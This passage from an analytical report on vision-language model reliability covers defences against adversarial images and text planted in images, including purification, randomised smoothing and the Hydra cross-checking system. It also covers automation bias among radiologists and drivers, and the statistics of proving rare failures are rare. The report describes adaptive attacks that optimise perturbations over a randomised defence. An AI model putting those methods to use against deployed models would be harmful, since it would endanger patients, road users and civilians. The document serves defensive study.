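*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences for driving, calls adversarial training impractical for large VLMs because it takes a lot of computation and lowers ordinary accuracy. The table suggests the accuracy loss can be modest. The computation is a stronger objection, because Malik and colleagues searched for each harmful change in three steps, each requiring another pass through the network, and started from encoders that others had already trained on attacked images at web scale.

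### Cleaning the image first

Input purification alters every image before the model processes it, to try to disrupt an attacker's pattern. The best recent results come from *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026), which averages neighbouring pixels slightly and then shifts, rotates or rescales the image.

The shift works because the encoder divides the image into patches, which are 14 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5. Moving an attacked image by three pixels changes how its pixels are grouped into patches, and in one example this restored the correct answer. Moving it by 14 pixels put the same pattern in the next patch, and the answer stayed wrong.

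The table gives the percentage of correct answers at a budget of 4/255. TextVQA requires the model to read words in photographs, and VQAv2 covers everyday scenes.

| Model and test | Original | Original, cleaned | Attacked | Attacked, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | 48.6 | 45.8 | 10.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TextVQA | 71.1 | 66.9 | 4.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 14.6 | 73.6 |
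| InternVL3.5-4B, TextVQA | 76.5 | 74.9 | 18.3 | 67.2 |

This is a large benefit for a method that needs no training and no extra pass through the VLM. The defence is less effective against larger perturbations. At 16/255, the budget used in many of the attacks on commercial models, LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.3% on TextVQA with the defence and 4.1% without it.

Smoothing lowered Qwen3.5's score by about four points on unaltered pictures with text but by only one on general scenes, probably because it blurs small letters. This is a concern for hospitals, since the edge of a collapsed lung can be as thin as a pen stroke. Chen and colleagues tested VLMs on everyday photographs, so their results don't show how many collapsed lungs the filter would hide.

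A more computationally demanding method adds noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The method in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) adds only as much noise as each image seems to need. The diffusion model takes extra time, and because it rebuilds detail based on what pictures usually look like, it could replace an unusual finding with normal tissue.

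Patches need a different defence. NutVLM tries to reconstruct each road image and checks where the reconstruction fails. If the errors are concentrated in one area, that area probably contains a patch, and the software covers it in grey. If they are spread across the frame, the cause is probably whole-image noise, and the software adds corrective wording to the prompt. The average improvements were small, at 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against whole-image noise. The grey mask could also hide an unusual road sign from the VLM if the software mistakes the sign for a patch.

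### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a system always shifts its images by three pixels, an attacker can optimise the adversarial pattern on shifted images, and the defence stops helping. In tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks worked best when the attacker had prepared for the same shift that the system used.

SmoothShift therefore picks its operations at random. The attacker can respond by averaging over many possible choices $\theta$ of the defence $\Phi_\theta$:

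$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\Phi_\theta(x+\delta), q, a)\bigr]$$

Attackers use the same method to make a printed patch work from many camera angles. It partly worked against SmoothShift, lowering accuracy on TextVQA below the figures in the table. Accuracy generally fell further as the attacker averaged over more choices, but it stayed above the undefended model's.

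Defences have a poor record against such attacks. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and defeated six completely and one partly. Many of those defences blocked the attacker's usual calculation but left the weakness in place. A defence can therefore pass a test with a standard attack and still fail against an attacker who changes method.

Randomness can create the same false impression in VLMs. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, averaging over noisy copies of an image appeared to protect a confidence score from an attack prepared without the defence, but an attack aimed at the averaged score succeeded in every combination tested. The same study also tested five low-compute purifiers, though not against an adaptive attack. It correctly treats those results as a lower bound on what a better attacker could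 do.

Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each image raised a standard VLM's accuracy under attack from near zero to roughly the level of adversarially trained models. The gain held against an attacker who averaged over the noise, but not against one who had full knowledge and could adapt without restriction. The defence may still be useful where attackers are strangers uploading files, but it is a weak basis for trusting a military system whose model an enemy might recover and study.

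### A guarantee, within limits

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, including adaptive ones. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the standard version for classifiers in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$, no change smaller than

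$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and $R$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a classifier answers "no pneumothorax" on 90% of noisy copies and "pneumothorax" on 10%, with $\sigma = 0.25$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$,

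$$R = \frac{0.25}{2} \times 2.56 = 0.32$$

That is a very small change. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, an attacker who altered every colour value equally would reach the limit at $0.32/\sqrt{150{,}528} = 0.0008$ each, about a fifth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. An attack that can change each value by up to 8/255 can reach a total of 12.2, which is 38 times the certified radius. To certify against this attack at the same probabilities, the system would need noise with a standard deviation of 9.5 on values that run from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognisable.

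The certificate also doesn't cover patches. Changing a square of 20 by 20 pixels by half the brightness range gives a total of 17. Rotating the image or changing the lighting can also exceed the limit, even if a person would barely notice.

The proof also assumes a fixed list of answers, which free text doesn't have. "No pneumothorax" and "the lungs are fully expanded" would count as different answers although they agree. A developer could reduce the VLM's report to yes/no questions and certify the answers, but the certificate wouldn't cover the rest of the report.

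The guarantee also doesn't show that an answer is true, only that it is stable. If a model reports a pneumothorax on nearly every noisy copy of a healthy X-ray, the method certifies the false finding. Certification is slow because the model has to process every noisy copy, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify an image. With a VLM that takes half a second per answer, even 1,000 copies would take more than eight minutes unless many computers shared the work.

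### Treating words in an image as untrusted

None of these defences helps much against false text in an image, which survives smoothing if the letters are large enough. In the brain-scan study by Akbasli and colleagues, a warning in the prompt helped only partly.

Stronger precautions act outside the model. Software can find and cover text before the VLM processes the image, or pass the words to the model separately, labelled as unverified. It can also run the model both with and without the text, which doubles the computation, and send the case to a person if the answers differ. The software may miss text that is too faint for a person to see.

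Covering text can also remove writing that the model needs. A hospital can avoid this by taking the patient's name and the side of the body from the image file's metadata and covering everything written on the image. A car has no such record of what a road worker's handheld sign says, so its VLM has to read it. The developer can limit the effect of a misread sign, for example by never letting text alone override the rule against driving into an occupied lane.

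### Hydra: one system against both failures

Hydra (Yu et al., April 2025) uses a language model to control several image models and check their outputs for contradictions. For example, to determine whether a photograph contains a chair, the language model first gets a description from the VLM being protected and a list of objects from the detector DETR. It judges from each whether there is a chair and records its reasons.

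If the two judgements agree, Hydra answers. Otherwise, it starts a loop of action and critique, in which it queries the protected VLM and two others about the object's features with questions such as "What objects are red in the image?", compares their answers and decides again. The loop ends when the controller's confidence is high enough or after a set number of rounds. The controller works only from text, so an altered image can mislead it only through the other models' outputs.

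Hydra did well on unaltered images. On the hardest part of POPE, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 82.3% to 91.7% and Qwen-VL-Chat's from 85.7% to 92.3%. Captions show what this costs:

| Model | Captions with an invented object (%) | With Hydra | Real objects mentioned (%) | With Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 82 | 56 | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 84 | 26 | 66.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 40 | 8 | 57.8 | 46.9 |

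With Hydra, Qwen-VL-Chat produced far fewer captions with invented objects, but it also left out about a fifth of the real objects it had previously mentioned. Yu and colleagues call this a natural trade-off. Omissions hardly matter in a holiday photograph, but for a radiologist or a driver, a missed object may be worse than an invented one.

Under attack, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 with Hydra fell from 93.7% to 87.3% on POPE, still better than with the two rival methods. On mPLUG-Owl, Hydra only tied with LogicCheckGPT, a simpler program that sends a model related questions and checks the answers for contradictions. Both scored 86.0% under one attack and 88.7% under the other, but the attacks had reduced Hydra's accuracy more.

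These tests were small, with 300 questions for each part of POPE and 50 images for the captions, and the VLMs date from 2023. The attackers also prepared their images on models outside Hydra and did not try to fool several of its parts at once. POPE may also overstate the benefit, because its questions come from the COCO photograph collection and DETR was trained to recognise exactly the 80 kinds of object in that collection. To get the same benefit, a hospital would need a reliable detector for each finding it cared about.

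Hydra is also slow. Yu and colleagues warn that its repeated reasoning may rule out real-time use, but they give no general figure for the delay. Even one extra round of reasoning could make a moving car respond too late.

Combining Hydra with another defence doesn't always help. When the researchers added JPEG compression, a common precaution against altered images, the share of Qwen-VL-Chat's captions with an invented object went from 8% back up to 20% on unattacked images. That is a difference of six captions out of 50, so it may be partly chance.

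### Does fixing one failure fix the other?

There is some reason to hope that one defence could address both hallucinations and attacks, because both can involve an answer that the real content of the image doesn't support. The evidential measure of uncertainty flags both hallucinations and attacked images. In *Poison as Cure*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues used an attacker's methods to reduce hallucination, searching for tiny changes to an image that made a VLM's answers depend more on the picture and less on patterns learned in training. The POPE scores of eight models rose by only 0.42 to 2.09 points, and finding each change required repeated queries to the model.

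Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered POPE scores in tests by Malik and colleagues. The standard CLIP encoder scored highest of all the versions tested but failed completely under their strong attack. FARE resisted the attack better but scored nine points lower on POPE. Malik and colleagues say that robust training improves the model's grounding in the image, but that holds only in comparison with other robust encoders. The lower scores could reflect missed objects as much as invented ones, since POPE's score combines the two.

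A model can resist adversarial images and still hallucinate. If it ignored its images and always gave the most likely answer to the question, no altered picture could affect it, but it would hallucinate constantly. Training a model to rely more on the image should reduce hallucination but could give an attacker who controls the image more influence, so developers have to test for both failures.

### Second opinions

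Asking a second model looks like an easy way to catch errors of either kind. If two models each err in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 0.01%, of cases. But models often fail on the same images. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors and $p$ is the error rate of each, then

$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.46, this gives $0.0001 + 0.46 \times 0.0099 = 0.00465$, or about 0.47%. In 100,000 scans, both models would be wrong about 465 times instead of 10. If the answer is yes or no, they would give the same wrong answer each time, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error. The second model would catch only 53% of the first one's mistakes.

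A correlation of 0.46 is lower than the averages reported in *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which compared 17 VLMs on 20,001 questions about photographs. The average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family, such as two versions of Qwen, and 0.53 between models of different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. A weighted vote among all 17 scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best model alone, a small gain for running 16 more models.

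Some of this correlation probably comes from ambiguous questions, on which people disagree too. The models' error rates were also well above 1%, so the figures may not apply to a system that rarely fails. A hospital or carmaker would have to measure the correlation on its own images.

When the models disagree, the system can send the case to a person, who then has to spend time reviewing it. If it instead reports a finding only when the models agree, it will miss more real findings, as the six-model vote on chest X-rays did. A checker that uses different evidence, such as the lidar behind Waymo's checks or an ultrasound scan of the same chest, is likely to share fewer errors with the VLM than a second VLM given the same picture would.

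## Can human reviewers catch the errors?

The usual safeguard against an unreliable model is to have a person check its output. This works only if the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the X-ray itself, enough time and skill to judge it, and the authority to reject the output. The error must also be one they can notice. A radiologist who edits the model's draft report usually has the evidence, skill and authority, but may be short of time and may not notice a finding that the draft omits. An officer who sees the label "military facility" on a map, with no recent image, has no independent evidence.

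### What wrong advice does to a reader

Wrong advice can mislead reviewers even when they can see the image themselves. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, looked for it in ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without help, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial detection program. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program got wrong. On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it.

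The program also raised false alarms on 14 mammograms without cancer. Readers did better on these with its help, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% unaided. Perhaps a false mark is easier to dismiss than an unmarked cancer is to find. Or the readers may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second, aided round, which would reduce both false alarms and detected cancers. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the order may also have mattered.

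The researchers tracked the readers' eyes and attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort, according to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). The readers' fixation rate fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, so reduced effort may not fully explain the missed cancers.

An earlier experiment found a larger difference in accuracy. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings they believed came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because correct advice probably raised the first figure. Taib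 and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

### Experience, warnings and looking first

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Even the most experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw their accuracy fall from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, wrong cancer risk estimates lowered the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%. Early-stage trainees became much less accurate, while advanced trainees' performance remained stable.

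Warnings are also weak protection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites an experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Reviewers can still adopt an AI's errors when they judge the image first, although this seems a more promising safeguard. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong ones in 36.1% of cases. When they judged the image first, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first may include mistakes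 the radiologists would have made anyway.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect among people who diagnosed X-rays before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, though among students the fall was 9.6 points.

### Drafted reports and growing trust

Most of these experiments used a mark, a rating or a diagnosis, and fewer have planted errors in a whole drafted report. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave three readers 20 chest CT scans, some with a standard template and some with a draft, and put one to three errors in half the drafts. Median reporting time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with a draft. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38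 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 30 reports started from a draft, and about half of those drafts contained planted errors. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' findings, so apart from the planted errors, they were probably better than what a VLM would produce from the scan. The screen also highlighted every abnormal finding, which made invented findings easier to spot than omitted ones. Several of the researchers work part-time for a radiology AI company.

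Reviewers may also check less as they get used to a system. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, five radiologists reviewed AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. Over the study, their average time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have become quicker at checking or simply checked less. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* notes that in related work one sceptical reader took longer with AI drafts, so careful checking can use up the time a draft saves.

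The largest record from real practice concerns an older kind of detector that looks for blood clots in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right or begun to defer to it, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

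Patient deaths stayed roughly level after the software was introduced. This is evidence against a large increase in harm, but a few extra missed clots would hardly affect the number of deaths. When the software found no clot, radiologists disagreed only 2–3% of the time, but a clot that both missed would count as agreement.

### When people do better with AI

AI can still help human reviewers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the software marks the right places, but it would make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

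A model's advice can make radiologists much more accurate. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists assessed brain MRI cases with and without the model DeepSeek-R1. Its advice led them to change 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 correctly and 24 incorrectly, which raised their accuracy from 77.2% to 93.2%. But the model worked from written findings and never had to interpret a scan, which VLMs often fail to do correctly.

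Human review also worked well for speech-recognition notes, reducing clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% according to *For the record*, a review of dictation tools. Reviewers need independent evidence to check a note against, and with dictation they can often tell what the doctor meant from the context or a recording.

Sometimes the model does better alone than with a person. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases each. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group, including those that had its advice. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found the same pattern among trainees and medical students reading chest X-rays. In such cases, the reviewers must have rejected correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones.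 These results support improving how reviewers and models work together, but they do not yet justify removing the reviewer, because the tests contained few of the rare failures that a reviewer is there to stop.

### Seconds, minutes and 5,000 targets a day

A radiologist can look at an X-ray again, ask a colleague or order another scan, but the first look is usually short. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 chest X-rays in 2021. They averaged 14.8 seconds per X-ray without AI and 13.3 with it. When the software found nothing, they took 10.8 seconds if they could see its result and 13.1 if they couldn't. Reading faster saves time on healthy patients, but it also shortens the search when the software has missed something.

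A driver supervising an automated car has to catch errors while the car is moving. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to resume control, known as the takeover time. A car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time. In the earlier example of the misread STOP paddle, the driver had about two seconds before comfortable braking would no longer be enough. Drivers in takeover experiments also usually get an alert, whereas a model that misreads a sign doesn't raise an alarm because it hasn't detected the error.

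Drivers can take much longer to retake control when nothing seems urgent. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that this took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Supervisors also stop watching. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. That crash isn't reported to have involved a VLM, but a driver supervising one would face the same boredom.

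For military targeting, the public figures describe volume. GZERO Media (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. Handled one after another around the clock, 5,000 targets would leave

$$\frac{24 \times 60 \times 60}{5{,}000} \approx 17 \text{ seconds each}$$

This is a capacity, not an observed review time. Many people can work in parallel, and processing a target doesn't necessarily mean approving a strike on it. If a team of 20, like the one in the exercises that CSIS describes, had to review all 5,000 targets in one 12-hour shift, each person would have 250 to review and just under three minutes per target. Giving each target half an hour of one person's attention would take more than 300 people, each working an eight-hour shift.

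The radiologists spent less than seventeen seconds on an average chest X-ray, but a radiologist has the relevant image on the screen. An officer may need to find newer images, check who uses a building and consider who is nearby. Manson describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on targets, with little information about why the system had flagged them. More time would not have helped him much without that information.

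### Why fluent text is hard to check

A box on an X-ray gives the reader one place to check, whereas checking the sentence "The lungs are clear" means searching both lungs. A drafted report may contain 20 such sentences, all equally well written whether right or wrong. A radiologist given a box still has to write the report, and so has to form an opinion. A draft turns that work into what Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, described to Palmer as "just QA-ing, making edits, and reviewing statements". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

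There is little direct evidence that fluency itself hides errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested. An experiment by Jiyoung Song and colleagues comes closer to testing it. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers judged 100 chest-imaging cases with diagnoses and rationales from OpenAI models. Better-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. If readers would otherwise have accepted 30% of wrong suggestions, they would then accept about 42%. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong cancer diagnosis that came with a persuasive rationale. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. No reader saw the same error as both a sentence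 and a box, so the experiment can't show which is worse.

### Designs that make checking easier

One option is to show which part of the image led to the AI's answer. Pesapane and colleagues added heatmaps, which colour the areas that influenced the AI most. The rate at which readers followed wrong advice fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's answer came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when the reader's did. But readers always used heatmaps in the last of three sessions, so practice may explain some of the gain. In an earlier experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians with biased AI advice were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, which was not a significant difference.

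The form of a written answer also affects how well reviewers catch errors. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The table shows each group's results.

| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's own accuracy (%) | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 25–31 |
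| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65 (first on list) | 2.5 | 63–80 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30 |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop considering others. The rates for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers with step-by-step reasoning, which explains some of the radiologists' gain. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it disappeared in cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. Song's results are another reason for caution, because a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

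A checklist may help reviewers catch more omissions than a general instruction to look for mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on AI programs that compare medical notes with consultation transcripts. The programs were close to chance at spotting missing facts until they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two methods detected only 36.9% of notes with omissions. The same paper cites an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness to the same degree. An X-ray interface could still have the radiologist record whether the lungs, heart, bones and tubes are normal before it shows the draft.

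Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors got them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Delaying the AI's answer may therefore protect against bad advice but also make good advice less useful. The delay also leaves a record of the doctor's initial judgement, which a hospital can use to find out whether the AI improved the decision.

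In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch recommended showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable. Probabilities help only if they are well calibrated, and current VLMs often produce poorly calibrated ones.

### The error rate of the person and the system together

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) observes that most studies evaluate the algorithm in isolation. Its error rate doesn't reveal how often a patient gets a wrong report. If the model is wrong with probability $w$, the reviewer leaves a share $m$ of its errors uncorrected and spoils a share $s$ of its correct answers, the final error rate is

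$$P(\text{final error}) = wm + (1-w)s$$

Suppose a model gets 10% of reports wrong and a radiologist working alone gets 5% wrong. If the radiologist accepts 36% of the model's wrong drafts, as Pesapane's readers did when the AI came first, and introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones, the final error rate is $0.10 \times 0.36 + 0.90 \times 0.01$, or 4.5%. That is barely better than the radiologist alone, and nine times the 0.5% of cases in which one might expect both to fail if their errors were independent.

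A better model may help less than its own error rate suggests. If that rate falls to 5% but the radiologist comes to trust the model and accepts 60% of its mistakes, the final error rate falls only to about 4%.

A hospital therefore has to test the radiologist alone, the model alone and the two together, on the same kinds of patient and at a normal working pace. It should count invented and missed findings separately, because reviewers may be good at catching one and poor at catching the other. It also has to repeat the test as staff get used to the system and after software updates. For a car, the equivalent measure is how often the supervising driver prevents harm after the model misreads a scene. For an army, it is how many wrong targets officers reject and how many they approve. The number of targets processed per day doesn't measure this.

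## How reliable must a system be, and how could anyone show it?

A system is reliable enough when the harm from its errors is acceptable for the use in question. That harm depends on how often the system makes each kind of error and how severe each kind is. People have to judge the severity, but simple arithmetic then gives the error rates that a developer must achieve. Proving that a system achieves them is harder, because the worst failures are rare and attackers don't behave like ordinary users.

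### When to act on an uncertain reading

Suppose a VLM reports a pneumothorax, and the probability that the patient really has one is $p$. Write $C_{FP}$ for the cost of a false alarm, which means acting when nothing is wrong, and $C_{FN}$ for the cost of a miss, which means failing to act when something is. Both costs count only the extra harm compared with the right decision. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is better when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

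$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

Charles Elkan set out this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Uncertain reading | Action | Cost of false alarm : cost of miss | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient may have a pneumothorax | Do an ultrasound scan | 1 : 50 | 2% |
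| The same, in a stable patient | Insert a chest tube without a scan | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| A road worker's paddle may say STOP | Stop the car | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A building may be a military target | Strike it | 99 : 1 | 99% |

The two pneumothorax rows show that the threshold for acting depends on the action, not on the model. A needless ultrasound does almost no harm, so a small suspicion justifies one. A needless chest tube can injure the patient, and a stable patient can usually wait for a scan, so inserting a tube requires stronger suspicion.

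In the road example, the car should stop even if the VLM gives a 99% probability that the paddle says SLOW. In the military example, a 1% chance that the building is a school is enough to withhold the strike. Whoever sets that threshold is weighing civilian lives against the military value of the strike, and the laws of war prohibit some attacks regardless of the result of that calculation.

The rule also needs a reliable probability. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a developer can set the threshold directly from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data are representative. Many VLMs are not calibrated. In the glare tests, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence was about 93% although most of its answers were wrong, so an 80% threshold would probably have let most of its mistakes through.

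### Why one accuracy score misleads

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 1% show a certain disease. A model detects 90% of the diseased cases (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the healthy ones (its specificity).

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 |

The model is right on 9,495 X-rays, so its accuracy is about 95%, but only 90 of its 585 alarms (15%) are true. A program that called every X-ray normal would be 99% accurate but would miss all 100 patients who have the condition.

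It is better to compare the two by the harm their errors cause. The model finds 90 patients whom that program would miss and raises 495 false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. With the invented harm values above, a 15% chance of disease easily justifies an ultrasound but falls far short of justifying a chest tube. For 80% of its alarms to be true, the model could raise only about 22 false ones, which requires a specificity of about 99.8%.

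The required specificity also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. In an emergency department where 20% of X-rays showed the disease, about 82% of the original model's alarms would be correct, assuming its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's figure for the share of alarms that are correct.

A second problem arises when a report covers many findings. Suppose a model checks each X-ray for 20 findings, with a specificity of 99% for each, and its errors are independent. The share of normal X-rays with at least one false finding is

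$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

A company could truthfully advertise 99% specificity for a product that puts a false finding on 18% of normal X-rays. This would happen if the product checked each X-ray for 20 findings, with 99% specificity for each and independent errors. Reducing that share to 1% would require a specificity of about 99.95% for each finding. Real errors tend to cluster, since a blurred image can cause several at once, so fewer reports would contain errors than this calculation suggests, but those reports would contain more errors each.

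### How many trials a rare failure demands

A test without failures doesn't show that a system never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of passing the test is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

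To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of pneumothoraxes, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 X-rays that show a pneumothorax, and the model would have to catch every one. HalluCXR contained 21 such X-rays. If one X-ray in 100 shows a pneumothorax, the hospital would have to collect about 30,000 X-rays to find 300. If the model missed one, the hospital would need about 475 such X-rays instead of 300.

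The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the failure rate is 95% likely to be below the bound, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

Adding up the bounds also gives too pessimistic a total, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. If a model passes 300 trials for each of ten kinds of failure, each bound is 1% and the total is 10%. But the ten true rates are unlikely to all be at their upper limits.

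### The 275 million miles

A driving test could show that a driverless car has basic skills, but not that it is safe, according to testimony from the research organisation RAND. The obvious alternative is to drive the car in traffic and count what goes wrong. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far it would have to go. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless car has to cover

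$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The table shows how the distance grows with harder questions and shrinks for more common events.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
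|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance at which a test would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A company can realistically collect enough miles to make claims about injuries and crashes, but perhaps not about deaths. Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, which is close to the first figure, but the cars' software changed during that time. Waymo itself calls the record "retrospective validation" and judges readiness by its safety case.

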